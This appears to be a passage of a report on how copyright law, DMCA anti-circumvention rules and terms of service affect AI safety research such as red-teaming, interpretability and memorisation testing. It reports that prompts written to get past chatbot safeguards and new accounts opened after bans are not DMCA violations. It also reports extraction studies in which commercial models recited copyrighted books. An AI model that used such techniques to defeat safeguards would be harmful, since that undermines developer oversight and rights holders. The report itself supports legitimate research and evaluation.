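Its condition about output is awkward for anyone studying memorisation, who wants to see the model reproduce the text.

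The next big ruling will probably come from Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the New York Times and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the main questions without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 friend-of-the-court briefs, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works and don't reproduce them. The publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, reply that the companies copied works without a licence in order to make products that compete with journalism. Stein had not ruled as of early December.

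The federal government supports the developers and told Stein that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability, as Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports. The main American library associations also joined a brief in favour of fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks that training the models was probably fair, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

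Stein's court is in the Second Circuit, so *HathiTrust*, *Google* and *Texaco* bind him. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore leave intact the precedents that protect searching and counting. It could still hurt researchers if he found that copying for training is unfair because a market for training licences now exists. Publishers might then sell licences for evaluation and interpretability too, and use *Texaco* to argue that researchers should buy them.

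### Memorisation tests and evaluation sets

To test memorisation, researchers typically give a model the beginning of a passage from a book and compare what it writes next with the original. They need a copy of the book, and if the model reproduces the text, it makes another copy of part of it.

The reference copy is easy to defend because a model's memory of a novel can only be tested against that novel. This answers the ROSS ruling's objection about convenience. Such tests also help courts, as the 50-word result did in *Kadrey*, and they can help either side. A test that recovered half a novel would be strong evidence for the novel's author.

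Publishing copied text is riskier than keeping it within the research team. A paper can report that a model reproduced 3,000 words of a book and print two sentences as proof, much as Google displayed snippets, but an appendix containing all 3,000 words would give readers part of the book. Releasing a model can carry the same risk. Researchers may train a model to memorise novels so that they can test a method of detecting memorisation. The copies serve the research and reach nobody else while the model stays on the university's computers. If the team released the model's weights, people could extract the novels, and neither the safeguards that helped Google nor the Copyright Office's favourable description would apply.

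Fair use is harder to claim for evaluation sets made from books. Suppose a team tests whether a model answers reliably about long documents by writing 600 questions on the plots of recent novels and posting them with the relevant chapters. Posting the chapters would be hard to defend, because people could read them for free. Posting the questions alone might also be hard to defend. In *Castle Rock Entertainment v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the Second Circuit ruled that a book of 643 trivia questions about the sitcom *Seinfeld* was not fair use. The judges reasoned that the events of an invented story, unlike facts about the real world, are the writers' creative expression, and that the book repackaged one kind of entertainment as another.

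The researchers' questions are meant to measure a model rather than entertain readers, which should be enough to distinguish them from the *Seinfeld* book. But the two are similar enough that a careful team would use many novels and ask a few questions about each. It could also publish page references and let other laboratories buy the books. Many evaluators already keep their test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also reduces the copyright risk.

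A company's evaluation before a launch is more vulnerable to a copyright claim than a university's. A publisher could use the reasoning in the ROSS ruling to argue that the test is one step in making a chatbot that competes with books. The company would reply that ROSS used its copies to train its product, while the test adds nothing from the book to the chatbot. This reply is strong if the company only measures the model's performance, but weaker if it then trains the model on the passages the model failed.

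### Where the copy came from

American judges disagree about how much it matters that a researcher's copy was pirated. Judge Alsup doubted that anyone could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book that was available to buy, even to research the facts in it. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the user made fair use of the copy and then immediately deleted it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reprints the passage, in which he adds that he need not decide the case on that rule. The passage is therefore a strong hint rather than a holding, but future plaintiffs will quote it.

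Chhabria was more lenient. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, but he judged the downloads together with the training they served. He would have given the piracy more weight if the downloads had helped the pirate sites. The Copyright Office took a position between the two judges. It said that knowingly using pirated works should count against the user but not decide the case.

Deceit can also count against a fair use defense. According to Brinsa, a footnote in the ROSS opinion describes employees trying to get into Westlaw with a law-firm investor's login and under false pretences. The judges wrote that this counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters.

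A safety team can usually avoid the problem by buying books, borrowing them through its library or collecting pages that anyone can read. It must also consider the separate ban on breaking digital locks if it uses e-books. But if a developer trained its model on a pirated collection, researchers may need that exact collection to find out which books appear in it twice, or which scanning errors the model has learned. They could answer Alsup's objection by arguing that they could not have bought what they needed, but no court appears to have considered this argument.

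The damages for wrongly relying on fair use depend on who did the copying. Owners who registered their works in time can choose damages set by statute, usually $750 to $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For a study that copied 1,000 novels, the usual minimum would be $750,000. Courts must waive these damages for employees of a nonprofit university or library who copied a work in the course of their jobs and reasonably believed the copying was fair. State universities have further protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) that Congress had not validly allowed copyright owners to sue states for damages. Neither protection covers a company's safety team, or an independent evaluator unless it counts as a nonprofit educational institution, a library or an archive.

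## Do digital locks and terms of service override the exemptions?

Researchers whose copying is clearly fair use can still break American law if they remove encryption to get the text. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, generally forbids bypassing a digital lock on a copyrighted work. Even without encryption, a contract such as a library's e-book licence or a chatbot's terms of service may forbid something that copyright law allows.

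### Breaking a lock

Suppose the Ohio university in the earlier example bought 1,000 e-books that their publishers had encrypted. Decrypting the books is a separate act from copying them and carries its own liability. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that breaking a digital lock can violate section 1201 even if nobody infringes copyright, though not every appeals court agrees. Statutory damages start at $200 per act of circumvention. If a court treated each book as one act, the university would owe at least $200,000, unless it proved that it had no reason to think it was breaking the law.

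Congress expected the ban to block some lawful uses, so it wrote a few permanent exemptions and a procedure for adding temporary ones. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular classes of works, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban is harming lawful uses of those works, or probably will within three years. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and the Register recommended more than two dozen in 2024.

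An exemption covers the person who breaks the lock, but section 1201 separately restricts supplying other people with the tools to do it, and few literary scholars can write decryption software themselves. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, warned that exemptions could become useless in practice if the people they cover can't get help.

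### The exemption for text and data mining

Since 2021, researchers at nonprofit universities and colleges have been allowed to break the digital locks on films and electronic books to build a collection for scholarly data mining or teaching. The university must have acquired each copy lawfully, must either own it or hold a licence that does not expire, and must keep the collection secure.

The Ohio team could therefore decrypt e-books that its university bought outright, but not those in a collection the library rents by the year. Like Article 3 in the EU, the exemption leaves out computer programs. AI companies, independent evaluators and unaffiliated researchers don't qualify.

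The 2024 round expanded the exemption so that a university may let researchers at other nonprofit universities log in and use its collection for their own projects. Until then, it could open its collection to outsiders only if they were working on the same project or checking its results. Mark Algee-Hewitt, who studies large archives of text, told the Copyright Office that his group could not tell what counted as collaboration and had become extremely cautious about sharing anything in copyright.

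It still may not send them a copy. The Register thought a secure login added little risk of piracy, whereas copies passed between institutions would reach people with less reason to protect them. She concluded that giving outside researchers access was probably fair use but sending them copies probably was not. A sceptical colleague in Michigan could therefore log in to the Ohio server and read the passages behind a feature label. Rerunning the whole study would be harder, because the colleague would need enough computing power on the Ohio side to run the model. The researchers who asked for the change had raised this difficulty, and one told the Office that some projects could not work without copying the files.

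Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* explains that the 2024 rule also lets researchers read and annotate works in the collection as part of the mining. The Ohio team may therefore read passages to label its features. In return, trade associations gained the right to ask about a university's security measures if they reasonably believe that the collection includes their members' works. The Register found no evidence of a breach, although publishers had argued that universities were neither willing nor able to keep the files safe.

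It was less clear whether universities could use the exemption to train models. In 2024 the Office accepted AI as a tool for mining but avoided the question of building training sets for generative models. It has since told the Association of American Publishers that the exemption permits breaking locks to compile training data for AI models (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*). A university that retrains a model on decrypted novels to test a safety fix can now cite that answer, provided the work is scholarly mining and meets the other conditions.

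### The petition for AI trustworthiness research

The security research exemption is open to more people because it doesn't require a university post. It lets anyone bypass the digital locks on software to find and correct security flaws in good faith. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have the system owner's permission, and must design the work to avoid harming anyone.

Many safety problems are not security flaws in the usual sense. A chatbot that gives women worse medical advice than men, for example, may be working as its developer built it. So in 2023 AI researchers petitioned for a new exemption. A set of academics represented by Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre joined them, as did the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. The wording in the Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) would have exempted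 good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs", with conditions copied from the security exemption.

The academics submitted an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals said that fear of legal action was discouraging independent testing. The letter is good evidence that the fear was common, but weaker evidence of how much research the fear prevented, because the signatories chose to sign and did not have to name a study they had abandoned.

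The supporters also cited a researcher who claimed that an image generator readily produced copyrighted pictures. The company that owned the generator closed his account and then the new ones he opened. It also rewrote its terms to threaten legal action against users who knowingly infringed copyright, if the infringement cost the company money. Another example was a team studying how chatbots' safeguards fail, which reported running only a small experiment because repeated attempts risked hitting usage limits and losing its accounts.

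The petition had support within the government. The Justice Department's computer crime section warned that the security exemption might not cover research into bias and other harmful outputs, and recommended protecting that research. Senator Mark Warner asked for the security exemption to cover safety flaws too. NTIA also supported a new exemption, but doubted that several of the obstacles the petitioners described were digital locks.

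The U.S. Copyright Office denied the proposed exemption for AI security research because it would not have removed the obstacles researchers faced. At the April 2024 hearing, staff first asked which copyrighted works the petitioners had in mind and which locks stood in the way, according to the transcript, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024). The petitioners pointed to closed accounts, limits on how often a user can send requests, and filters that block certain prompts or answers. The Register decided that these were ways for a company to control a service on its own computers, and that a researcher who got past them was not circumventing a lock within the meaning of section 1201. A Copyright Office official also said that the obstacles were the providers' own terms and rules in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*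 (2024).

The refusal helped researchers in one respect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that the Office found three common practices do not by themselves breach section 1201: writing prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a suspension, and getting round request limits. A company that threatens a tester with a section 1201 lawsuit over any of them now has to explain why the Office was wrong. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws and had campaigned for the exemption, describes the result in much the same way in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*.

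But the Office's reading doesn't bind courts, and it doesn't cover encryption. Suppose a company puts an encrypted language model inside a phone app. A researcher can probably rely on the security exemption if she decrypts the model to look for a security hole, but probably not if she decrypts the same file to test whether the model treats men and women differently.

The Register stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the value of the research. The Librarian added that section 1201 is "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" and agreed with the Register that Congress and regulators should consider research on AI trustworthiness.

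### The 2027 round

The current round will settle the exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The mining and security exemptions therefore look likely to be renewed.

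The Office also received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, by Gayed's count, and sorted them, together with the disputed medical renewal, into ten classes. The classes he names cover captioning, playing discs, smart TVs, video games and repair, and none concerns AI research. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to comment, opponents until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. Hearings will follow in the spring.

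New petitions were due by 24 August, so anyone who missed that date must wait for the next round, whose exemptions would start in 2030. Missing the deadline matters little to people who test chatbots online, because a second petition like the first would probably fail for the reasons given in 2024. It matters more to anyone who needs to open an encrypted model on a device.

### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

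The Copyright Office treated the obstacles as a matter between companies and their users, so testers have to check the terms they agreed to. AI companies' terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, collect data automatically or use a model's answers to train a competing one, and they rarely include an exception for research. A company can sue a tester for breach of contract, but its losses from a few hundred unusual questions would usually be small, and closing the account is much quicker. A university halfway through a six-month comparison of model versions could lose access to the model, leaving a gap in its data that nobody could fill later.

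American researchers also used to worry that breaking a website's terms might be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He broke his department's rules, but he was entitled to use the database, so the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his access. Under this ruling, people who are allowed into part of a system do not exceed their access by using it for a bad reason. The justices left open whether contract terms, as well as technical barriers, can put part of a system off limits.

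A federal judge in Washington had reached a similar result for researchers a year earlier. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. The judge decided that breaking such terms would not violate the Act.

A researcher who returns to a service after a ban faces more legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had sent it a formal demand to stop and tried to block it. A tester who opens a new account after a suspension may therefore comply with section 1201, as the Copyright Office reads it, and still risk liability under the Act. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy does not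 stop a company from suing, and it was not written for tests of bias or accuracy.

Copying pages that anyone can read without logging in carries less risk. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that copying public profiles probably did not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The data company hiQ still lost, because the trial judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

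### Contracts that European researchers can ignore

The same problem affects the Ohio team's e-books. American publishers can use a licence to prohibit uses that copyright law would treat as fair, according to a critical post published by the Authors Alliance, and the library signs that licence for the whole campus. A licence that bans computational analysis can stop the team even if the files have no encryption. Researchers interviewed in 2023 for the Authors Alliance (2024) report on text and data mining described restrictive licences, legal uncertainty and universities reluctant to take risks. The interviews can't show how many projects stopped, but they explain why researchers hesitate to use an exemption that seems to cover them.

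Article 7 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with Article 3, the mining exception for research organisations. The Munich team can therefore ignore a clause in its library's licence that forbids mining. A company's safety team that relies on Article 4 can't, because Article 7 does not override contract terms that conflict with that article. British law also makes such clauses unenforceable against research covered by section 29A.

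The directive deals with digital locks less directly. A researcher in Munich generally may not break the lock herself. If a publisher offers no way for her to use the exception, the member state must make sure it does, and German law lets her demand one from the publisher. This can take months, which is too long for a doctoral student with a deadline. Publishers may also protect their servers, for example by limiting how fast a university downloads articles, but only as far as security requires.

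Article 7 also doesn't help Europeans who test chatbots. It overrides terms that stop researchers from copying and analysing works, but a clause against getting round a chatbot's safeguards restricts how people use a service. A German professor who loses her account for asking a model dangerous questions is in much the same position as an American professor.

In its October 2026 submission to the European Commission, Creative Commons asked for a wider research exception that neither contracts nor digital locks could override. The exception would apply across the EU and would not ban commercial use, so that universities could work with companies. Even this exception would not necessarily stop an AI company from closing a researcher's account.

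### Websites that turn crawlers away

Many sites now try to keep out automated visitors without relying on a contract. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that studies training data, published *Consent in Crisis*, which tracked changes in the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains. These domains supplied text to three widely used training collections. In a single year, new robots.txt rules restricted about 5% of all the text in one of the collections, C4, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

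The audit measured the restrictions websites requested, which crawlers can ignore. It doesn't show how many researchers obeyed or gave up. Still, a careful university will usually respect these files, and few sites distinguish a doctoral student's crawler from one that collects text for a commercial chatbot. An interpretability team that rebuilds a web collection from published addresses will therefore find more and more of it missing, especially from news sites and other well-kept sources.

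If a robots.txt file or a system that blocks bots counted as a digital lock, getting around it could also violate section 1201. Judge Stein, who is handling the New York Times case, ruled in late 2025 that a robots.txt file does not effectively control access and is more like a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Active blocking is harder to classify because it keeps some visitors out. Google sued SerpApi, a company that sells data copied from Google's search results, under section 1201. A judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile, according to Techdirt. Reddit has brought a similar claim against SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity over posts they obtained through Google's results.

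In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Stoltz (2026) argues that researchers and journalists need automated tools to make sense of the huge amount of material online, and that laws like section 1201 hinder them. Google and Reddit are suing commercial scrapers, but a ruling that anti-bot systems are digital locks would also apply to a sociologist collecting forum posts. She could not count on the mining exemption either, because it covers only films and books that her university owns or has licensed permanently.

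### A safe harbour for testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers who test their systems in good faith: not to take legal action against them, and not to punish them by closing their accounts, or at least to give them a fair way to get an account back. A researcher protected only from lawsuits could still lose the account needed to finish the study. The open letter with more than 350 signatories endorsed the paper.

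Companies already make the first promise to people who report ordinary security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that their policies usually leave out other problems, such as discrimination or inaccurate answers, so a researcher who steals a test password and reports it may have better protection than one who finds that a chatbot insults Muslims.

A serious objection to the second promise is that a company that sees hundreds of requests for help with a poison can't easily tell a safety researcher from a poisoner, and many poisoners would claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or having someone outside the company review suspensions. Vetting would make the promise safer to give, but it would favour people with university posts, and much useful testing comes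 from people without them.

AI companies have been more willing to open their systems to evaluators they choose. Under the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026, METR and a few other organisations get far deeper access than any safe harbour would give them, and their contracts specify what they may do and publish. Those contracts don't protect a graduate student who notices something strange in a chatbot's answers and still has to decide whether to keep testing and risk losing the account.

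## What do interpretability, memorisation and dataset audits need from real training data?

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model runs it on her own computers, so a closed account cannot interrupt her study. She still needs text to run through the model. Any large and varied collection will do for some questions, but others require the documents the developer trained the model on, which may be secret, pirated or no longer online.

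### Training a sparse autoencoder

In the earlier example, a university team used a second program to search a language model's activity for features. This kind of program is usually a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that researchers train separately from the model they study.

When a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret, because each responds to many unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a much longer one, in which each entry stands for one feature and almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from it. If x is the model's activity for one token, the two steps are:

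f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here f is the list of features, x̂ is the rebuilt activity, and σ is a function that sets weak signals to zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c until x̂ is close to x, while keeping very few features active. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders with up to 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active for any token. Because so few features can be active at once, the network does best if each one stands for something that recurs, such as the language of legal disclaimers.

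The autoencoder is trained on a language model's recorded activity, not on text, but recording that activity requires running the model over a lot of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early demonstration of the method, used the Pile, a large public collection of text. The researchers saved the model's activity at one layer as lists of numbers and trained the autoencoder on 5 to 50 million of these lists. Training took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

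Recordings of a model's activations are much bigger than the text that produced them. A mid-sized model may produce about 4,000 numbers per token at each layer, so ten million tokens, or roughly 40 megabytes of English, become about 80 gigabytes of recordings per layer. Deleting the recordings and keeping the text is therefore often cheaper, but the text is the part copyright law protects most clearly.

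What researchers can find in a model depends on the text they run through it. When Paulo and colleagues used a ten-million-token sample of web text, 15% of the features in one large autoencoder never became active, so nobody could label them. With a filtered version of the Pile, which was closer to the training data, only 1% were inactive.

Researchers can avoid using other people's text by having the model generate its own. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) prompted models with only the marker that opens a document and trained autoencoders on the output, usually about 100 million tokens. They trained each autoencoder twice from different random starting points and counted the features that appeared both times. For one Pythia model, the two runs shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% to 22% when the text came from collections of written instructions. In most of the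 other models, ordinary web text led to more shared features than the model's own text. But the model's own text produced fewer features that respond to random nonsense in five of seven models, so it is a reasonable substitute for real text, though not a full one.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* that models writing without a prompt often repeat their training text. The repeated text is mostly licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data.

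### Why the labels come with passages

Researchers label the thousands of unnamed features in a trained autoencoder from the passages that activate them. Paulo and colleagues automated this by showing a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature and asking for a description. Another model then used the description to guess which new passages would activate the feature, and poor guesses indicated a poor description. Describing a million features this way would cost about $200.

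When the labeller saw only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the descriptions were precise but missed the feature's weaker uses. A wider sample sometimes made them too vague. Anyone who doubts a description therefore needs to see passages from the whole range of activation, along with some that don't activate the feature.

This is why interpretability researchers often publish passages. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features from many models, labels one feature of a small Pythia model "copyright and creation details in a document". The feature's page draws on 32,768 passages of 128 tokens from the filtered Pile. Showing a few lines for one feature looks like quotation, but 40 passages for each of 131,000 features would come to about 168 million tokens, nearly 17 times the size of the sample they came from. Many passages would overlap, but together they could reprint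 much of the sample in fragments. The right to mine text under European law, discussed earlier, does not include a right to post it.

Researchers can publish the autoencoder itself more easily. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) announced a large set of interpretability tools for the company's open-weight Gemma models. Anyone can use such tools on their own text. They can also test some features without any collected text, by switching a feature on and seeing what the model writes. The announcement illustrates this with an assistant that starts talking like a pirate after someone activates its pirate features. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple explanation in terms of the text it reads. For features like that, switching them on is better evidence than any number of passages. Switching features on can't show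 which real documents activate a feature that responds to, say, threats, so most labels still depend on text.

### Measuring memorisation in open-weight models

Memorisation studies need specific works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They picked half at random. The rest included popular and obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

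The team took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the chance of the whole continuation is the product of 50 probabilities:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A model that gives each correct token a 90% probability has only about a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. The team counted a passage as memorised if this chance was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. It repeated the calculation every ten characters, which meant about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

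To check that lucky guesses did not pass the threshold, the researchers ran the same test on books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In the example they describe, no passage came close to 0.1%, apart from copyright notices and famous quotations. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. In their example, a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, the test flagged only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

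Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were striking exceptions. For two books, the table gives the share of the text that fell inside passages a model would continue exactly with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
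|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

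How much of a book a model memorises depends on the model's size and the developer's choices. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist* at the 0.1% threshold, while two models of similar size from Chinese companies had memorised about 4% and 6%. All three had trained on Books3, so having a book in the training data does not mean that a model will memorise it.

The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a prompt of a few words. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

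These results show why the team needed complete books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A study that sampled a page from each book would have reported the small average and might have missed the memorisation of *1984*. An American researcher accused of copying too much could make this argument under the third fair use factor.

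It is less clear whether the researcher needs the pirated file. The Books3 copy of *Harry Potter* has British spellings, so a test that counts only exact matches would find fewer if the team used a shop-bought American edition. A measure that tolerates small differences would mostly solve this. For *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) bought every book they used and still found plenty of copying.

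A memorisation study also needs text the model has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that reproducing a training passage does not by itself prove memorisation, because a model can sometimes guess comparable text from outside its training data just as often. Researchers should set their threshold by testing similar passages that were not in the training data. This makes it hard to avoid copyright by studying only old books, because an out-of-copyright novel has usually been online in many copies for years and is a poor example of unseen text. The safest choice is a book published after the model's training ended, which is almost always in copyright.

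### What 2026 work found in commercial models

Companies do not usually let outsiders see all the probabilities their models compute, so Cooper's method does not work on those models. Researchers have to make the model write out the text and compare it with the book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 13 books and four commercial models in August and September 2025. It counted only near-exact runs of at least 100 words, in the right order.

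Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied without any attempt to defeat their safeguards. Claude wrote out nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less of a book. The settings differed from model to model, so the results can't be used to rank the companies, but they show that a refusal is poor evidence that a model has not memorised something.

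Ahmed and colleagues took the reference texts from a copy of Books3 that they keep on a university computing cluster for research only. They told the four developers what they had found and waited 90 days before publishing. They released full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright in the United States. Readers can check those two comparisons in detail but have to rely on the reported word counts for Harry Potter.

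Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that further training can make commercial models recite books. Before the extra training, GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of 81 books. Afterwards, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85% to 90% of some books. Even when the extra training used only one author's novels, the models recited books by other authors.

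The 90% figure counts any match of five words or more, so it is less striking than it sounds. When the models had trained on one author and were tested on others, runs of five to nine words made up about three-quarters of the matching text. Still, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline*, which is too much to be chance. The study suggests that safety training mostly hides memorised text rather than removing it. This makes a test of the finished chatbot, like the one in *Kadrey* that found no more than 50 words, weaker evidence in court of what the model has memorised.

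None of these experiments measures what ordinary users see. Barmina and colleagues tested this by comparing two kinds of prompt. When they gave models the openings of training documents, the longest matching run averaged 25 to 32 tokens. When they used everyday sentences, or sentences from similar sources the model had not seen, the average was 13 to 18 tokens. The second figure is more relevant to accidental leaks, and the first to deliberate copying.

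The team could make this comparison only because it had the complete training data for its models and could search that data for every sentence the models generated. The researchers note that this requirement rules out most open-weight models, whose developers don't release their training data.

### Tracing an answer to its source

OLMoTrace, a tool from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, lets the public do similar lookups in the open training data of the institute's OLMo models. It searches about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

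The institute first builds a sorted index of the training data so that a computer can find any phrase quickly. When the model answers a question, the tool finds stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps the longest and most unusual ones. It then fetches up to ten documents that contain each stretch and ranks them by how closely they match the conversation. Tracing an answer this way takes about four and a half seconds. If OLMo's answer includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a training document that contains the same words and often see which web page it came from.

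This is useful to a safety researcher who wants to know where a piece of bad medical advice came from, but the developers warn against reading too much into a match. The tool finds documents that contain the same words but cannot show that any of them caused the answer. It also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool lost track of the source of longer pieces of code once the variables had been renamed. An honest report would therefore describe a match as a lead to follow up.

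The copying is considerable. The institute keeps both the original data and an index from which it can display the text. The tool shows 80 tokens around each match, or 500 on request, which is about a page of a paperback and far more than the snippets in Google's book search. The developers acknowledge that the tool could expose copyrighted works and personal information. Search makes it easy, for example, to find someone's home address among three billion documents.

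The index is also expensive to build. Barmina and colleagues had to write their own version of the software because they found that only part of OLMoTrace's code was public. Indexing the data behind the newer OLMo 3 took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and produced 52 terabytes of files. A small university might be legally allowed to build such an index but unable to afford it.

When a model's training data is secret, outsiders can only infer what it contains. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched two web collections, totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the passages their models had recited. About 61% of the passages were missing, including 90% of those longer than 150 words, but 80 of the study's 81 books were in Books3 or Library Genesis. This suggests that the developers trained on whole books, but the evidence is circumstantial. The developers could settle the question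 by checking their training data.

### The withdrawal of Books3 and the Pile

Outside researchers used to have access to a large training dataset that included books. EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer collective, released the Pile at the end of 2020. It contained about 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including web pages, scientific papers, computer code and Books3, a collection of books. In the summer of 2023, the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance sent takedown notices, and the site hosting the main public copies removed those copies. Hugging Face later disabled its copy of Books3.

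By then EleutherAI had published Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It had trained them all on the Pile, in the same order, and saved copies of each model at many points during training. Unlike most other models, Pythia therefore let researchers study when a behaviour appeared and which documents the model had just been trained on.

The Pythia models stayed online after the Pile went offline, and research on them continued. Cho and colleagues chose Pythia in 2025 because they needed a model with public training data, and Neuronpedia's Pythia page uses the filtered Pile. Cooper and colleagues' Pythia results came from Books3 itself. But a new team that wants to repeat such work has no official source for the books. It can ask a colleague for an old copy or download one from an unofficial site, and both would be risky. The team would struggle to show lawful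 access in Europe, and Judge Alsup's view of pirated copies would count against it in the United States.

The withdrawal protected authors who had never agreed to the use of their books, but it probably did little to stop companies that already had the files. It also made some published findings harder to check. An established laboratory with a copy of Books3 can still test a claim about what Pythia memorised, but a doctoral student who starts this year may not be able to.

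### What the substitutes can and cannot do

The filtered Pile leaves out Books3 and four other parts, including film subtitles, and keeps roughly three-quarters of the text. The volunteer who made it called it "uncopyrighted", but it still includes a large crawl of ordinary web pages, most of which are under copyright. It works very well for training and labelling autoencoders, as the 1% figure for silent features indicates, but is much less useful for tracing a model's outputs to their sources. If a phrase that Pythia produces does not appear in the filtered version, the researcher can't tell whether the phrase is new or came from one of the missing novels.

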